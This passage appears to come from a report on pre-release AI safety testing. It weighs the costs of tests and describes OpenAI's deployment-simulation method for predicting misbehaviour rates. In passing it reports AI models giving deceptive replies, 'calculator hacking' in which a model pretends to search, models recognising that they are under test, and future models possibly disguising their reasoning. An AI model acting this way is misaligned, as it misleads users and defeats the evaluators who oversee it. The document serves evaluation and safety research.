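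A cheap test is safer for rejecting bad systems early than for approving systems. In the example at the start, suppose a quick screen sends only a tenth of models on to the full test but misses a tenth of the faults the full test would catch. The screen saves 90 per cent of the $2.25 million for testing and delay, or about $2 million, and reduces the expected benefit by $500,000, so it is worthwhile. But if the possible loss were $10 billion, the missed faults would reduce the expected benefit by $5 million, and every model should have the full test.

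Running a test alongside other work removes the cost of delay without making the test less thorough. In the version of the example with a 0.2 per cent chance of a fault, this reduces the test's cost from about $3.2 million to $1.2 million, which is still more than its benefit of $1 million. If better design also halves the false-alarm rate, the cost falls to about $750,000 and the test becomes worth running.

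Testing earlier can have the same effect, and it leaves more time for repairs, provided that somebody makes them.

### Can a simulation replace some safety tests?

OpenAI has automated part of its testing by replaying old conversations with a new model. It described the method, which it calls deployment simulation, in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The steps are:

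1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, and remove information that identifies them.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use another AI model to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and to count the known kinds.
5. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

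If 10 replies in a sample of 100,000 are deceptive, the predicted rate after release is also 10 in 100,000. OpenAI has to build the system only once and can then reuse it, while people have to write new questions for most traditional tests.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. All the researchers work for OpenAI. For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses in advance and predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The predictions weren't quite forecasts, though, because they included an update OpenAI made to the system after releasing the model.

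| Hypothesis for GPT-5.4 | Result |
|---|---|
| The simulation predicts rates better than assuming that nothing has changed since the previous model | Not supported (*p* = 0.66); closer for 11 of 20 kinds |
| It predicts better than tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before | Supported, narrowly (*p* = 0.047); closer for 6 of 9 kinds |
| No new kind of misbehaviour appears in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations | The researchers found none |

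The first result is weaker evidence against the simulation than it appears, because many rates had hardly changed since the previous model, so assuming no change was often a good guess. But that assumption can never reveal that a new model is worse. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the older tests on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

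OpenAI reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main suspected cause, but only predictions for later models can show whether the fix worked.

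The method has the clear advantage of making tests harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 per cent for real conversations and far below the nearly 100 per cent for traditional tests. Apollo Research could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised that it was being tested.

Deployment simulation can also avoid some of the damage that tests cause. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, using another AI model to simulate the outside systems. When that model had enough information, including the original code and past responses from the tools, an AI judge could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones. A test that uses simulated systems can't break into a real company, though the simulating model could have read-only access to some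 network services.

However, the simulation is nearly useless for detecting the rare catastrophes that justify the most burdensome gates. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. The sample also comes from users of an older model, who may not have asked for things that only the new one can do. And detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which future models may leave out or disguise.

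For these reasons, OpenAI describes the simulation as a supplement to expert attacks and targeted tests. It could still replace some handwritten tests for common misbehaviour, freeing the people who write them to work on the rare dangers.

External evaluators can use a weaker version without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Using public data would help evaluators compare developers, but they would still need access to the unreleased model.

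Before dropping an older test, a developer could run it alongside the simulation for several releases and record each case in which only the older test changed a decision. If there were none, the test would be a good candidate for removal, provided it was meant to find common problems. For a test meant to find a one-in-a-million danger, several releases without such a case would be almost no evidence that the test is safe to drop.
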